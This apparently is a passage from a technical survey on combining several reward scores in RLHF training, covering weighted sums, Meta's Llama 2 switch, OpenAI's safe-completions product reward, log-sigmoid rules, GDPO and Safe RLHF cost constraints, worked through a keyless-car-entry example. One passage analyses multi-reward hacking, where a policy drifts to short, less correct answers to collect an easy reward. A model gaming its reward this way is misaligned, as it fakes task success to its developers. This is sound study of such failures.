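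The objective with the most weight may not decide which response scores higher. Suppose ArmoRM's gate puts 0.8 on safety and 0.2 on helpfulness for a question about medication. Both responses score 0.95 for safety, but their helpfulness scores are 0.9 and 0.5. Because the safety scores are equal, helpfulness decides the choice, with a weighted difference of $0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$. In *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that when a reward model routes prompts to different experts, the routing weights show which prompts an expert receives but not how it judges the responses. They propose characterising each expert by the pairs in which its contributions to the chosen and rejected responses differ most.

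Even a correct breakdown of the reward by objective depends on what the labels mean. ArmoRM's "honesty" score is the predicted GPT-4 honesty rating from UltraFeedback, minus a multiple of predicted verbosity. The division of credit is also partly arbitrary because the scores are correlated, and the gate could have put the same weight on a similar score and produced almost the same ranking. All 19 scores are computed from the same frozen network, so they will all miss any property of a response that the network fails to represent.

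An auditor can at least test each score separately, which a single total does not allow. OpenAI's researchers compared their grader with human labels one proposition at a time, and the Peking University team compared the cost model's zero with human safety grades. Wu and colleagues inspected 20 mistakes by their relevance scorer. All 20 concerned background information whose relevance was debatable, and the scorer rarely rejected a direct answer to the question. The auditor would therefore know to distrust a low relevance score for background information and to take a low score for a direct answer more seriously.

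## How separate scores are combined into one reward

An auditor can use separate scores as they are, but reinforcement learning needs one number per response, so a developer still has to choose a combination rule. The choice matters most when several answers are defensible. Take a dual-use question, one whose answer could serve a legitimate purpose or a harmful one. Someone asks how thieves get into cars with keyless entry. A language model can explain the method step by step, describe the weakness in general terms with advice on protecting a car, or refuse. Suppose the helpfulness and safety models both return scores from 0 to 1:

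| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Partial | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 |

No answer beats another on both scores, so all three are on the Pareto front.

### Linear weighting

With a weight of $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on safety, the full answer's total is $0.2 + 0.7w$, the partial answer's is $0.9 - 0.3w$, and the refusal's is $1 - 0.9w$. The refusal has the highest total when $w$ is below 1/6, the partial answer when $w$ is between 1/6 and 0.7, and the full answer when $w$ is above 0.7. The partial answer therefore stays highest when the weight rises from 0.2 to 0.65, but the full answer overtakes it when the weight rises from 0.69 to 0.71.

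The KL penalty makes this change gradual, because the best policy scales the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, as in the derivation of DPO. If the reference model gives the three answers equal probability and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy has these probabilities:

| Weight on helpfulness | Full | Partial | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
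| 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

These numbers depend on $\beta$ and the reference model as well as the weight, so a developer who copies another team's weights cannot count on getting the same balance. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, a weight of 0.8 would give the partial answer a probability of less than 1 per cent. If the reference model refused 90 per cent of the time and split the rest evenly, a weight of 0.5 with $\beta = 0.1$ would give the partial answer a probability of 0.28 instead of 0.79.

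### Does linear weighting miss part of the Pareto front?

Linear weighting is often criticized because no choice of weights can reach some outcomes on the Pareto front. For example, if the partial answer is replaced with a weaker one that scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.55 for safety, it is still on the front, since the full answer is less safe and the refusal less helpful. Its total is $0.55 - 0.05w$, which exceeds the full answer's only when $w$ is below 0.47 and the refusal's only when $w$ is above 0.53, so no weight ranks it first. Multiplying the two scores instead gives 0.18 for the full answer, 0.275 for the partial one and 0.10 for the refusal, so the partial answer ranks first.

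*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports the same difficulty in small simulated environments. Even with 11 sets of weights, linear weighting missed solutions in the non-convex parts of the front, where a point lies below the straight line between its neighbours. The non-linear Chebyshev rule, which scores an outcome by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, also left considerable gaps, so using a non-linear formula does not guarantee that training will find the solutions linear weighting missed.

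The criticism looks different once policies can be random. A policy that gives the full answer half the time and refuses otherwise averages 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety, which matches the weaker partial answer on helpfulness and beats it on safety. With 52 per cent full answers and 48 per cent refusals, the averages are 0.516 and 0.584. Both are higher than the partial answer's scores, so the partial answer is not on the Pareto front when policies are judged by their averages.

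*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves the general result for problems with finitely many states and actions. The average scores that randomized policies can reach form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents, and every Pareto-optimal policy can be reached with some choice of positive linear weights. Linear weights can miss some Pareto-optimal policies if each policy must always take the same action in the same situation. The result for randomized policies still holds with a KL penalty, because the penalty is convex in the policy's probabilities. If we treat closeness to the reference model as one more objective, each policy on the enlarged front can be reached with some choice of weights and $\beta$, apart from limiting cases.

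When scores are averaged over many prompts, the policy doesn't have to be random. A policy that always answers half of all dual-use questions in full and always refuses the other half has nearly the same averages as one that fully answers or refuses each question with equal probability.

High average scores may still be the wrong goal. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example with three actions that yield (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Alternating between the first two gives a higher average on both objectives than the third, but the survey warns that tossing a coin to choose a patient's treatment may be inappropriate. Similarly, the half-and-half policy for the keyless-entry question has an average safety score of 0.6, but half the people who ask get complete instructions, which score 0.2 for safety.

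The disagreement therefore turns on where the rule applies. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) recommends applying it to each outcome if a user's benefit comes from a single run, and to the averages if it comes from many runs. For linear rules the two coincide, as *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) explains. For a product they don't:

| Policy | Average of the products | Product of the averages |
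|---|---|---|
| Always the weaker partial answer | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Half full answers, half refusals | 0.14 | 0.30 |

PPO scores each response separately, so using the product as the reward corresponds to the first column and favours the partial answer. With the same reference model and $\beta = 0.1$ as before, the weaker partial answer has a probability of 0.64 under the product and 0.28 under equal linear weights. A developer who cares about averages can instead require a minimum average safety score and enforce it with a multiplier adjusted during training.

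The criticism of linear weighting is correct for single responses and for restricted classes of policies, such as those that always give the same answer to the same prompt, but not for averages over unrestricted policies. A graph of average helpfulness against average safety can therefore mislead when every individual response needs to be acceptable, because a policy that always gives the weaker partial answer appears below one that mixes full answers with refusals.

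### Switching between scores

A switch uses one score in some cases and another score in the rest. Meta used one for the chat models described in *Llama 2* (2023). It had trained separate helpfulness and safety models, since the tension between the two objectives might confuse a single model. The combined reward was

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is flagged as risky or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

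where $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ the helpfulness score. Meta's team then converted the result from the 0-to-1 scale to an unbounded one, standardised it and subtracted the KL penalty.

This rule never selects the partial answer from the original three. If someone has flagged the question, only safety counts and the refusal wins with 1.0. If nobody has, the full answer's safety score of 0.2 is above the threshold, so only helpfulness counts and the full answer wins with 0.9. The partial answer comes second in both cases. The choice between refusing and answering in full therefore depends on the flag, and dual-use questions are inherently hard to flag correctly.

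A threshold of 0.25 would help, because the partial answer would then win on an unflagged prompt. It would receive its helpfulness score of 0.6, while the full answer would receive its safety score of 0.2 and the refusal its helpfulness score of 0.1. The full answer would still outrank the refusal, because the rule compares the full answer's safety score with the refusal's helpfulness score as if both measured the same thing.

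Meta chose the 0.15 threshold by testing the safety model on its own data. Of the responses that scored below the threshold, 89 per cent were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55 per cent of all unsafe responses. The other 45 per cent would receive their full helpfulness score on any unflagged prompt. A higher threshold would have caught more of them, but the reward would then have ignored the helpfulness of more safe responses.

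### Multiplying the scores

OpenAI took a different approach for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward that multiplies helpfulness by safety:

$$R = h \cdot s, \qquad 0 \le h, s \le 1$$

The safety score is 1 for a response that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and a value in between for a minor one. Multiplying the scores gives 0.18 for the original full answer, 0.54 for the partial one and 0.10 for the refusal. A response with a safety score of 0 has a reward of 0, however helpful it is. Under linear weighting, enough helpfulness can always make up for poor safety if the scores have no upper limit.

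The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a safer alternative. If the refusal included good advice on preventing car theft, its helpfulness might rise from 0.1 to 0.5, and its reward from 0.10 to 0.50, close to the partial answer's reward. The definition of helpfulness therefore affects what the policy learns as much as the multiplication does.

Rescaling scores and adding a constant to them affect sums and products differently. Doubling every helpfulness score doubles its influence in a weighted sum but leaves a ranking by products unchanged. Adding a constant to every score leaves a ranking by weighted sums unchanged but can change a ranking by products. If we add 3 to every score in the example with the weaker partial answer, the products become 12.48, 12.43 and 12.40, and the full answer wins. Two negative scores also multiply to a positive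 reward. A developer who multiplies scores therefore has to know where zero is, but ordinary Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero.

In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two models resembling o4-mini, one to either comply or refuse and the other with safe-completions. A reasoning model graded four responses from each model to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completions model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on benign and malicious ones, although it was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit activities. Among safe responses to malicious prompts, its helpfulness was more than 1 point higher on a scale of 1 to 4. The gains on benign and dual-use prompts were smaller.

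Three to five people also compared each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The table gives the share of responses they judged safe and the share of comparisons in which they found a model's response more helpful, with ties counting for neither model.

| Model | Safe | More helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment, refusal training | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Controlled experiment, safe-completions | 0.90 | 0.53 |
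| o3 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.90 | 0.56 |

On 620 prompts about biological risks, the two models in the controlled comparison were equally safe, and the safe-completions model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. Of the production models, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses carried moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. But these two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability.

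Even the controlled experiment does not isolate the effect of multiplication. The safe-completions model learned from different written examples, which taught it three kinds of response (a direct answer, a limited answer, and a refusal with an alternative) instead of two. No model in the experiment was trained on a weighted sum of the same two scores. In the keyless-entry example, a weighted sum with any weight between 1/6 and 0.7 would also have selected the original partial answer. The results are good evidence that rewarding partial answers works better than training a model to comply or refuse, but they do not show that a non-linear rule was necessary, which the flexibility argument's second claim requires.

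### Adding log-sigmoid scores

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a rule from an explicit goal: the policy should favour responses that are good on every objective at once. They count a response as good on an objective if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$, where $r_i$ is the response's reward on objective $i$ and $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference response's. If the judgments on different objectives are independent for a given prompt and response, the probability of being good on all of them is the product of these probabilities. The reward is its logarithm:

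$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

The logarithm suits the KL-penalised objective because, with $\beta = 1$, the best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by $e^{u}$, the probability that the response is good on every objective. Subtracting the reference response's reward removes the arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores, so the rule avoids the zero-point problem of a plain product. If the scores in the keyless-entry example are probabilities of beating a reference, the rule ranks the answers the same way multiplication does.

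Suppose one response has a 90 per cent chance of beating the reference on each of two objectives, and another has a 45 per cent chance on one and a 99 per cent chance on the other. Their raw Bradley-Terry rewards add up to the same total, because the second response's high score makes up for its low one. The new rule uses the product of the probabilities, which is 0.81 for the first response and about 0.45 for the second. The first response's probability relative to the second is therefore 1.8 times what it was in the reference model.

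The rule also adds little reward for improving a response that is already good. With $\beta = 1$, raising a response's chance of beating the reference from 99 to 99.9 per cent increases its relative probability tenfold under raw rewards, but only by a factor of 1.01 after the transformation. The smaller increase is safer because the reward model is unlikely to reliably distinguish two such responses.

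The reference responses replace the weights as the way to set priorities between objectives. Lowering the helpfulness reference makes the helpfulness term easier to satisfy, so training concentrates on safety. In their experiments on both objectives, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used two settings. When picking the best of several samples, they set the references at the median score of the starting model's responses. For reinforcement learning, they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. They acknowledge that better settings may exist. A reference such as "as good as the starting model's median response" is easier to interpret than a weight of "0.5".

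The assumption that helpfulness and safety judgments are independent can fail when annotators read a request differently. Suppose half of them think the person asking about keyless entry is a security researcher and find the full answer both helpful and safe, while the other half suspect a thief and find it neither. The chance that an annotator finds it both helpful and safe is 0.5, but multiplying the separate chances, each 0.5, gives 0.25. Separate reward models cannot correct this error because neither contains information about how the two judgments are correlated.

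To test the rule, the team trained reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness on Anthropic's public preference data, then used PPO on a small PaLM 2 model. The log-sigmoid sum did better than the best of nine linear weightings. It also did better when the team drew up to 191 responses and kept the one with the highest combined reward. The second test involved no reinforcement learning, so differences in how training went cannot explain its result. A response counted as a success if it beat the starting model's median on both objectives. This measure closely matches the goal from which the rule was derived, so the results show that the rule achieves its purpose. Someone willing to trade one objective for another might still prefer linear weighting.

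### Paying one reward only when another is high enough

A threshold can also decide whether an additional reward counts at all. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, define such a reward, which amounts to

$$\tilde r_k = g\,r_k$$

where the gate $g$ is 1 once the score for objective $l$ reaches a threshold $t$, and 0 below it. Objective $k$ earns nothing until then. Unlike Meta's switch, this rule keeps the score for objective $l$ in the total throughout. Suppose helpfulness counts only when safety is at least 0.5, and the developer then applies linear weights. The full answer keeps only its weighted safety score, and the weaker partial answer, which no linear weight could select before, now wins whenever helpfulness has a weight above 0.53. Raising the threshold to 0.6 disqualifies its helpfulness score as well, and the refusal wins at every weight below 1.

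Developers often use this form when one objective is much easier than the other. Almost any model can write a short answer to a maths problem, but a correct one is harder. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, analyse a simplified case in which a policy can pursue brevity or correctness, and each score is 0 or 1. The brief strategy always earns the brevity reward and is correct with probability $\eta$. The careful strategy satisfies both scores with probability $\eta$, and otherwise earns only the correctness reward with probability $\rho$. For any rule $f$ that treats the two scores alike, the brief strategy's expected reward is higher by

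$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\big(f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big)$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.9$ and a plain sum, the brief strategy leads by 0.09. They prove that an idealised version of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation, a PPO variant that compares responses to the same prompt) then converges to the brief strategy, even if the policy initially favours the careful one. If brevity is rewarded only when the answer is correct, the careful strategy instead leads by $(1-\eta)\rho = 0.81$.

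A larger weight on correctness can also reverse the preference, but it must exceed the brevity weight divided by $\rho$. When $\rho = 0.9$, an increase of just over 11 per cent is enough, but when $\rho = 0.1$, a tenfold increase is needed. No single weight works for all prompts and models because $\rho$ varies between them, whereas the threshold works for any $\rho$ above zero. The proof requires the reward to be higher for success on one score than for success on neither, so it does not cover a product of the two scores, which is zero in both cases.

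A hard cut-off discards differences among the responses that fail. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) uses a softer version that caps a failing response's additional score at its main score. If safety is the main score and 0.5 the pass mark, the full answer's helpfulness drops from 0.9 to its safety score of 0.2, instead of to zero.

Among responses that pass, the additional reward can still have more influence than its weight suggests, because the training algorithm may rescale the scores before they affect the policy. Some versions of GRPO, for example, standardise each score within the group of responses to a prompt. Suppose all eight responses in a group are correct, but one is slightly too long and has a brevity score 0.01 below the rest. After standardising, that response gets a total of −2.47. In a group with four correct, brief answers and four wrong ones that score zero on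 both correctness and brevity, each wrong answer gets only −1.87. Leng and colleagues point out that a trivial difference in length is therefore penalised more in the first group than a wrong answer is in the second. They correct this by giving the same additional score to all responses that have the highest possible main score.

### Who chooses the rule, and what happens when people disagree

Each of these rules requires a choice of weight, threshold, reference response or definition of "safe", and in the systems described here, developers made that choice. OpenAI's safety score measures compliance with OpenAI's own policy, which the company revised as part of the safe-completions work. For requests about wrongdoing, the revision changed the main test from whether the user seemed to want instructions to whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm. A revision like this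 can change which answer scores highest even though the formula $h \cdot s$ stays the same.

In OpenAI's human evaluation, reviewers did not see the policy and judged safety by their own standards. When asked to weigh safety and helpfulness together, they preferred the safe-completions models more often. This is an outside check on OpenAI's choices, but pooled preferences do not show whether some groups consistently disagreed with the majority.

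Suppose 90 per cent of users give helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and the other 10 per cent give it a weight of 0.1. They value the original three answers as follows:

| Answer | Majority | Minority | Average over all users | Less satisfied group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.76 | 0.27 | **0.71** | 0.27 |
| Partial | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.68 | **0.66** |
| Refusal | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

Averaging over users selects the full answer, which gives each member of the majority 0.10 more than the partial answer and each member of the minority 0.60 less. A max-min rule, which chooses the policy whose least satisfied group does best, selects the partial answer.

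If a policy can choose between answers at random, max-min does slightly better by giving full answers 30 per cent of the time and partial answers 70 per cent of the time, which scores 0.69 for both groups. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows how to find such a solution when the aim is to protect the worst-performing objective, by searching for the linear weights that make the best achievable total lowest. The same calculation works for groups with linear preferences. Here it gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7, at which full and partial answers have the same total. Any mixture of the two also has that total, so the weight alone does not determine the mixture.

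Max-min protects the minority regardless of its size, so the result in this example would be the same whether the minority were 1 per cent of users or 40 per cent. Some people will consider this fair, while others will think it gives the minority a veto. The result also depends heavily on the scorers' scales. The two groups value a policy equally only if its average helpfulness equals its average safety, and at the chosen mixture both are 0.69. If the safety model gave systematically lower scores, the compromise would change even if nobody's priorities had.

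Another possibility is to offer several policies instead of a single compromise. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) describes a convex coverage set, a collection of policies that includes a best one for every possible set of linear weights, and so for every person with linear preferences. In the example, the majority could have full answers and the minority could have refusals. This works well for brevity, where one user's choice hardly affects anyone else, but less well for safety, because the people whose cars are stolen may never have used the language model.

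Linear weights also cannot represent everyone's view. Someone who rejects any answer with a safety score below 0.5, however helpful it is, has no weight to contribute to an average. A developer has to either apply that person's threshold to everyone or overrule it.

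## How the balance is adjusted during training

A developer may be able to set a limit on harm without knowing how much helpfulness to give up for a gain in safety. An algorithm can then adjust the weight on safety during training to try to keep harm within that limit. Other algorithms adjust the weights without such a limit, for example by giving more weight to the objective that the policy has learned least. All of these algorithms score new responses throughout training, which is an advantage of reinforcement learning according to the third claim of the flexibility argument.

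### A limit on average cost

Safe RLHF uses a reward model for helpfulness, $R$, and the cost model $C$ whose zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. The policy has to earn as much reward as it can while its average cost stays within a limit:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C = \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0$$

The developer chooses $d$. With $d = 0$ the average cost may be at most 0, and with $d = 3$ it may be at most −3, well inside the safe region.

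The Lagrangian method, a standard technique for optimising under constraints, turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$, called the multiplier. Training alternates between two updates. PPO first improves the policy on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. The algorithm then updates the multiplier:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learning rate, and a moving average of recent costs estimates $J_C$. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. Updating the logarithm of $\lambda$ keeps $\lambda$ positive.

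The following invented run starts with $\lambda = 1$ and uses $\alpha = 0.1$. The last column gives the cost's share of the total weight, $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.

| Update | Average cost relative to the limit | New multiplier | Share of weight on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 above | 1.35 | 57% |
| 2 | 2 above | 1.77 | 64% |
| 3 | 0.5 above | 1.93 | 66% |
| 4 | 1 below | 1.59 | 61% |

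At the third update, the policy's average cost is only slightly above the limit, but the multiplier still rises because any excess increases it. The multiplier starts to fall only when the average cost drops below the limit. The policy's loss divides reward and cost by $1+\lambda$, so a large multiplier changes the balance between them without making the KL penalty negligible.

*Safe RLHF* compared this procedure with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, starting from Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 judged how often each trained policy beat Alpaca on helpfulness and on harmlessness. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 improved helpfulness but reduced harmlessness, and weights of 5 and above did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave better compromises, but neither did as well as the policy trained with the multiplier.

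This is the most direct evidence that a moving balance can beat a fixed one, but it may not show that the movement itself helps. In theory, if the policy is unrestricted, the best policy under a limit on average cost is also the best policy for some fixed weight, which is the value at which the multiplier settles. The multiplier therefore saves the developer from searching for that weight, and the seven fixed weights tested may have missed it. A run with the weight fixed at the multiplier's final value would show whether the movement helps, for instance by letting the policy learn to be helpful before the penalty grows.

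Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the team's evaluation prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, and human judges found the final policy much more helpful than Alpaca. The multiplier does not account for all of this improvement. Each round also brought new preference labels and new reward and cost models, and from the second round the researchers added prompts that had elicited unsafe responses from the previous policy. They also adjusted the balance by hand, tightening the limit from 0 to −3 after the first round.

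### Harmful responses under a safe average

The team first wrote the constraint to apply to every response, then applied it to the average cost instead, because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that every possible response is safe. The difference matters when harm is rare and severe. If 95 out of 100 responses have a cost of −2 and the other five have a cost of 20, the average is −0.9, so the policy meets a limit of 0.

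*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) shows the problem outside language models, in simulated navigation and locomotion. Policies can meet a limit on average cost while a small fraction of episodes far exceed it. The paper measures tail risk as the average cost of the worst 10 per cent of episodes, which would be 9 in the example above.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) addresses tail risk by constraining the whole distribution of costs. The trained policy must put less probability on high costs than the reference model does. If three out of 100 answers from the reference model had a cost of 20, a policy that gave five such answers would fail, whatever its average cost. This rule catches rare harms that don't show up in the average, but it is a weak requirement when the reference model is itself unsafe.

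Two other methods keep the limit on average cost but try to enforce it more reliably. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address the risk that a policy meets the limit on a sample of responses by luck. They split the prompts into two sets and train the policy on the first under a pessimistic limit, which adds a margin to the average cost in proportion to the spread of the costs. They then run a statistical test on the second set and release the policy only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is within the limit. Otherwise the procedure returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can fall back on the original model.

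Suppose the limit is 0, and the policy's costs on held-out prompts average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 2. With 400 prompts, the 95 per cent upper bound on the average cost is about $-0.1 + 1.65 \times 2/\sqrt{400} = 0.065$, which is above the limit, so the policy fails. With 1,600 prompts and the same average and standard deviation, the bound is about −0.018, so the policy passes.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the probability of their method returning a policy that breaks the limit stays below a level the developer chooses, up to the approximation in the statistical test. They report safer and more helpful policies than earlier methods for three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The guarantee still covers only the average cost, as measured by the cost model. Chittepu and colleagues also train the cost model without the term that anchors zero at the safety boundary, so even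 a statistically sound test can enforce a limit that has no clear meaning.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to the multiplier itself, which they consider unstable and laborious to tune. They maximise

$$J_R - \lambda \max(J_C,\, 0)$$

with a fixed $\lambda$. The penalty applies in full when the average cost is over the limit and disappears when it is not. They prove that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$ if $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the reward. With rewards of up to 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, $\lambda$ would have to be 100. In practice they choose a moderate value by trial and do not use $R_{\max}$, so the theorem may promise little about the policies they trained. They state that their method, too, enforces safety on average and not for each response.

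They also replaced the cost model. Five responses to a prompt yield ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the ranking part of the original loss can outweigh the labels and push a safe response's cost above zero merely because another response was safer. They found that the original model also reacts to alarming words. When an answer told a novelist to call a locksmith because picking a lock without tools is unrealistic, the model rated it unsafe. The replacement is a classifier trained on 2,500 responses labeled safe or unsafe, including safe responses that contain sensitive terms.

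On 1,172 prompts, human judges preferred the new policy to the Safe RLHF policy in about 54 per cent of comparisons for helpfulness and 59 per cent for harmlessness, counting ties as half. Pandit and colleagues changed the cost model and the penalty together, so the result does not show which change helped. The Safe RLHF team had tried using a safety classifier to supply the costs, but it reduced harm much less than their cost model did. The two findings may differ because the later project deliberately included misleading keywords in its classifier training data.

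### How GRPO can lose the difference between rewards

Many recent projects replace PPO with GRPO, which needs no value model. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, and each response's advantage measures how far its reward is from the group's average:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. With several objectives, developers usually add the rewards together and then calculate advantages from the totals.

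*GDPO* (Liu et al., January 2026) showed that summing the rewards before normalizing them discards information. Suppose a policy writes two responses to a prompt, and each can earn one point for correctness and one for format. In one group the totals are 0 and 1, and in another they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives the same advantages in both groups, −0.7071 and 0.7071, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. A response that satisfies both objectives is therefore reinforced no more strongly than one that satisfies only one.

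GDPO applies the formula to each reward separately and then adds the results:

| Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.7071, 0.7071 | −0.7071, 0.7071 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.7071, 0.7071 | −1.4142, 1.4142 |

In the first row, the two responses differ on only one reward, so the other contributes nothing. In the second row, both rewards contribute 0.7071. A final step standardises the sums across the batch so adding objectives does not make the updates larger.

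GDPO does not always distinguish responses that satisfy different objectives. Suppose that two of three responses satisfy only the first objective and the third satisfies only the second. Each response has a total reward of 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of 0. GDPO computes non-zero advantages for each reward separately, but with equal weights these cancel, and all three responses again get 0. Liu and colleagues describe this as a case where GDPO gives non-zero advantages, which is true only before the advantages are summed.

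Dropping the division by the standard deviation would be a simpler fix, and would give ±0.5 and ±1 in the two groups above. The team tried this when training Qwen2.5 models to call external tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for following the required format. The table gives averages over five training runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, tested on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard.

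| Training method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

Without the division, the model never learned the format. For the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 40.87 per cent with GDPO and 39.20 per cent with GRPO, and the rate of correct format was 82.23 per cent with GDPO and 81.64 per cent with GRPO.

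In mathematics, one reward was for a correct answer and the other was for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. The hardest test was AIME, a set of competition problems. The table gives accuracy, followed by the share of responses over the length limit.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 29.4% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
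| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 2.5% | 56.9% / 0.1% |

Both methods made responses much shorter and lost some accuracy on AIME, but GDPO lost less accuracy. Across the three models and five mathematics tests, GDPO had fewer overlong responses in all 15 comparisons, but it was more accurate in only ten, with four losses and one tie.

For programming, the team first trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with two rewards, one for passing tests and one for staying within the length limit. GDPO passed more tests than GRPO on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points, with responses of similar length. When the team added a third reward, for code that runs without errors, the two methods' pass rates were within a percentage point of each other, but GDPO had fewer overlong responses and fewer bugs on every benchmark. On CodeContests, 2.5 per cent of its programs had bugs, against 3.9 per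 cent for GRPO.

GDPO makes every reward vary equally within a group before applying the weights, but it does not choose the balance between objectives. This is the same standardisation that gave a weight of 0.5 a clearer meaning, repeated for each prompt.

### When changing a weight has little effect

Even with standardised rewards, changing a weight may not have the effect the developer intended. Liu and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-R1-7B by keeping the weight on correctness at 1 and lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. A lower weight should let the model write longer answers when a problem needs them.

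Reducing the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 0.4 percentage points under GRPO and 1.3 under GDPO, and not always in the expected direction. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. The length reward was so easy to earn that the policy reached nearly the full score within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped at first. This is expected from the analysis of brief and careful strategies in the previous section, where the weight needed to protect correctness depends on how hard the problems are.

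The GRPO formula gives another reason for the weak response to the weights. Suppose all four responses to a hard problem are wrong and two of them are short enough. With a weight of $w$ on length, the totals are $w$, $w$, 0 and 0. For any positive $w$, GRPO turns these into advantages of 0.87 for the short responses and −0.87 for the others. The weight cancels out, so on problems that the policy never solves, a weight of 0.25 favours short answers as strongly as a weight of 1. Under GDPO, the weight multiplies the standardised rewards and does not cancel in this way, so the weak response there must have another cause, most likely the difference in difficulty.

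A threshold reward, which gives credit for brevity only when the answer is correct, worked better. When all four responses are wrong, none of them gets credit for length, so there is no pressure to be brief. Switching to this reward raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, above the 55.4 per cent the model had before training, but it also raised the share of overlong responses from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent and the share of overlong responses from 2.1 to 29.2 per cent.

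The threshold also made the effect of the weights more predictable. With it, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong responses for both algorithms. A developer who wants to control the balance predictably through the weights may therefore have to change the form of the reward first. The experiment supports the flexibility argument's second claim, that non-linear rules can be useful, but weakens its first, that changing the balance only requires changing the weights.

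### Two ways to reward progress

A policy can learn brevity in a few dozen steps and still be improving at mathematics hundreds of steps later, so a weight that suits the beginning of training may waste effort near the end. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two methods for adjusting the weights during training, only one of which requires the developer to supply weights.

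The first method measures progress by hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area covered by the outcomes found so far. Each outcome covers the rectangle between itself and a fixed reference point. Suppose earlier versions of a policy scored (0.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8) on two objectives, with the reference point at (0, 0). Their rectangles overlap and together cover an area of 0.48. A new version that scores (0.7, 0.7) adds 0.09, but one that scores (0.5, 0.3) adds nothing because (0.8, 0.4) is better on both objectives.

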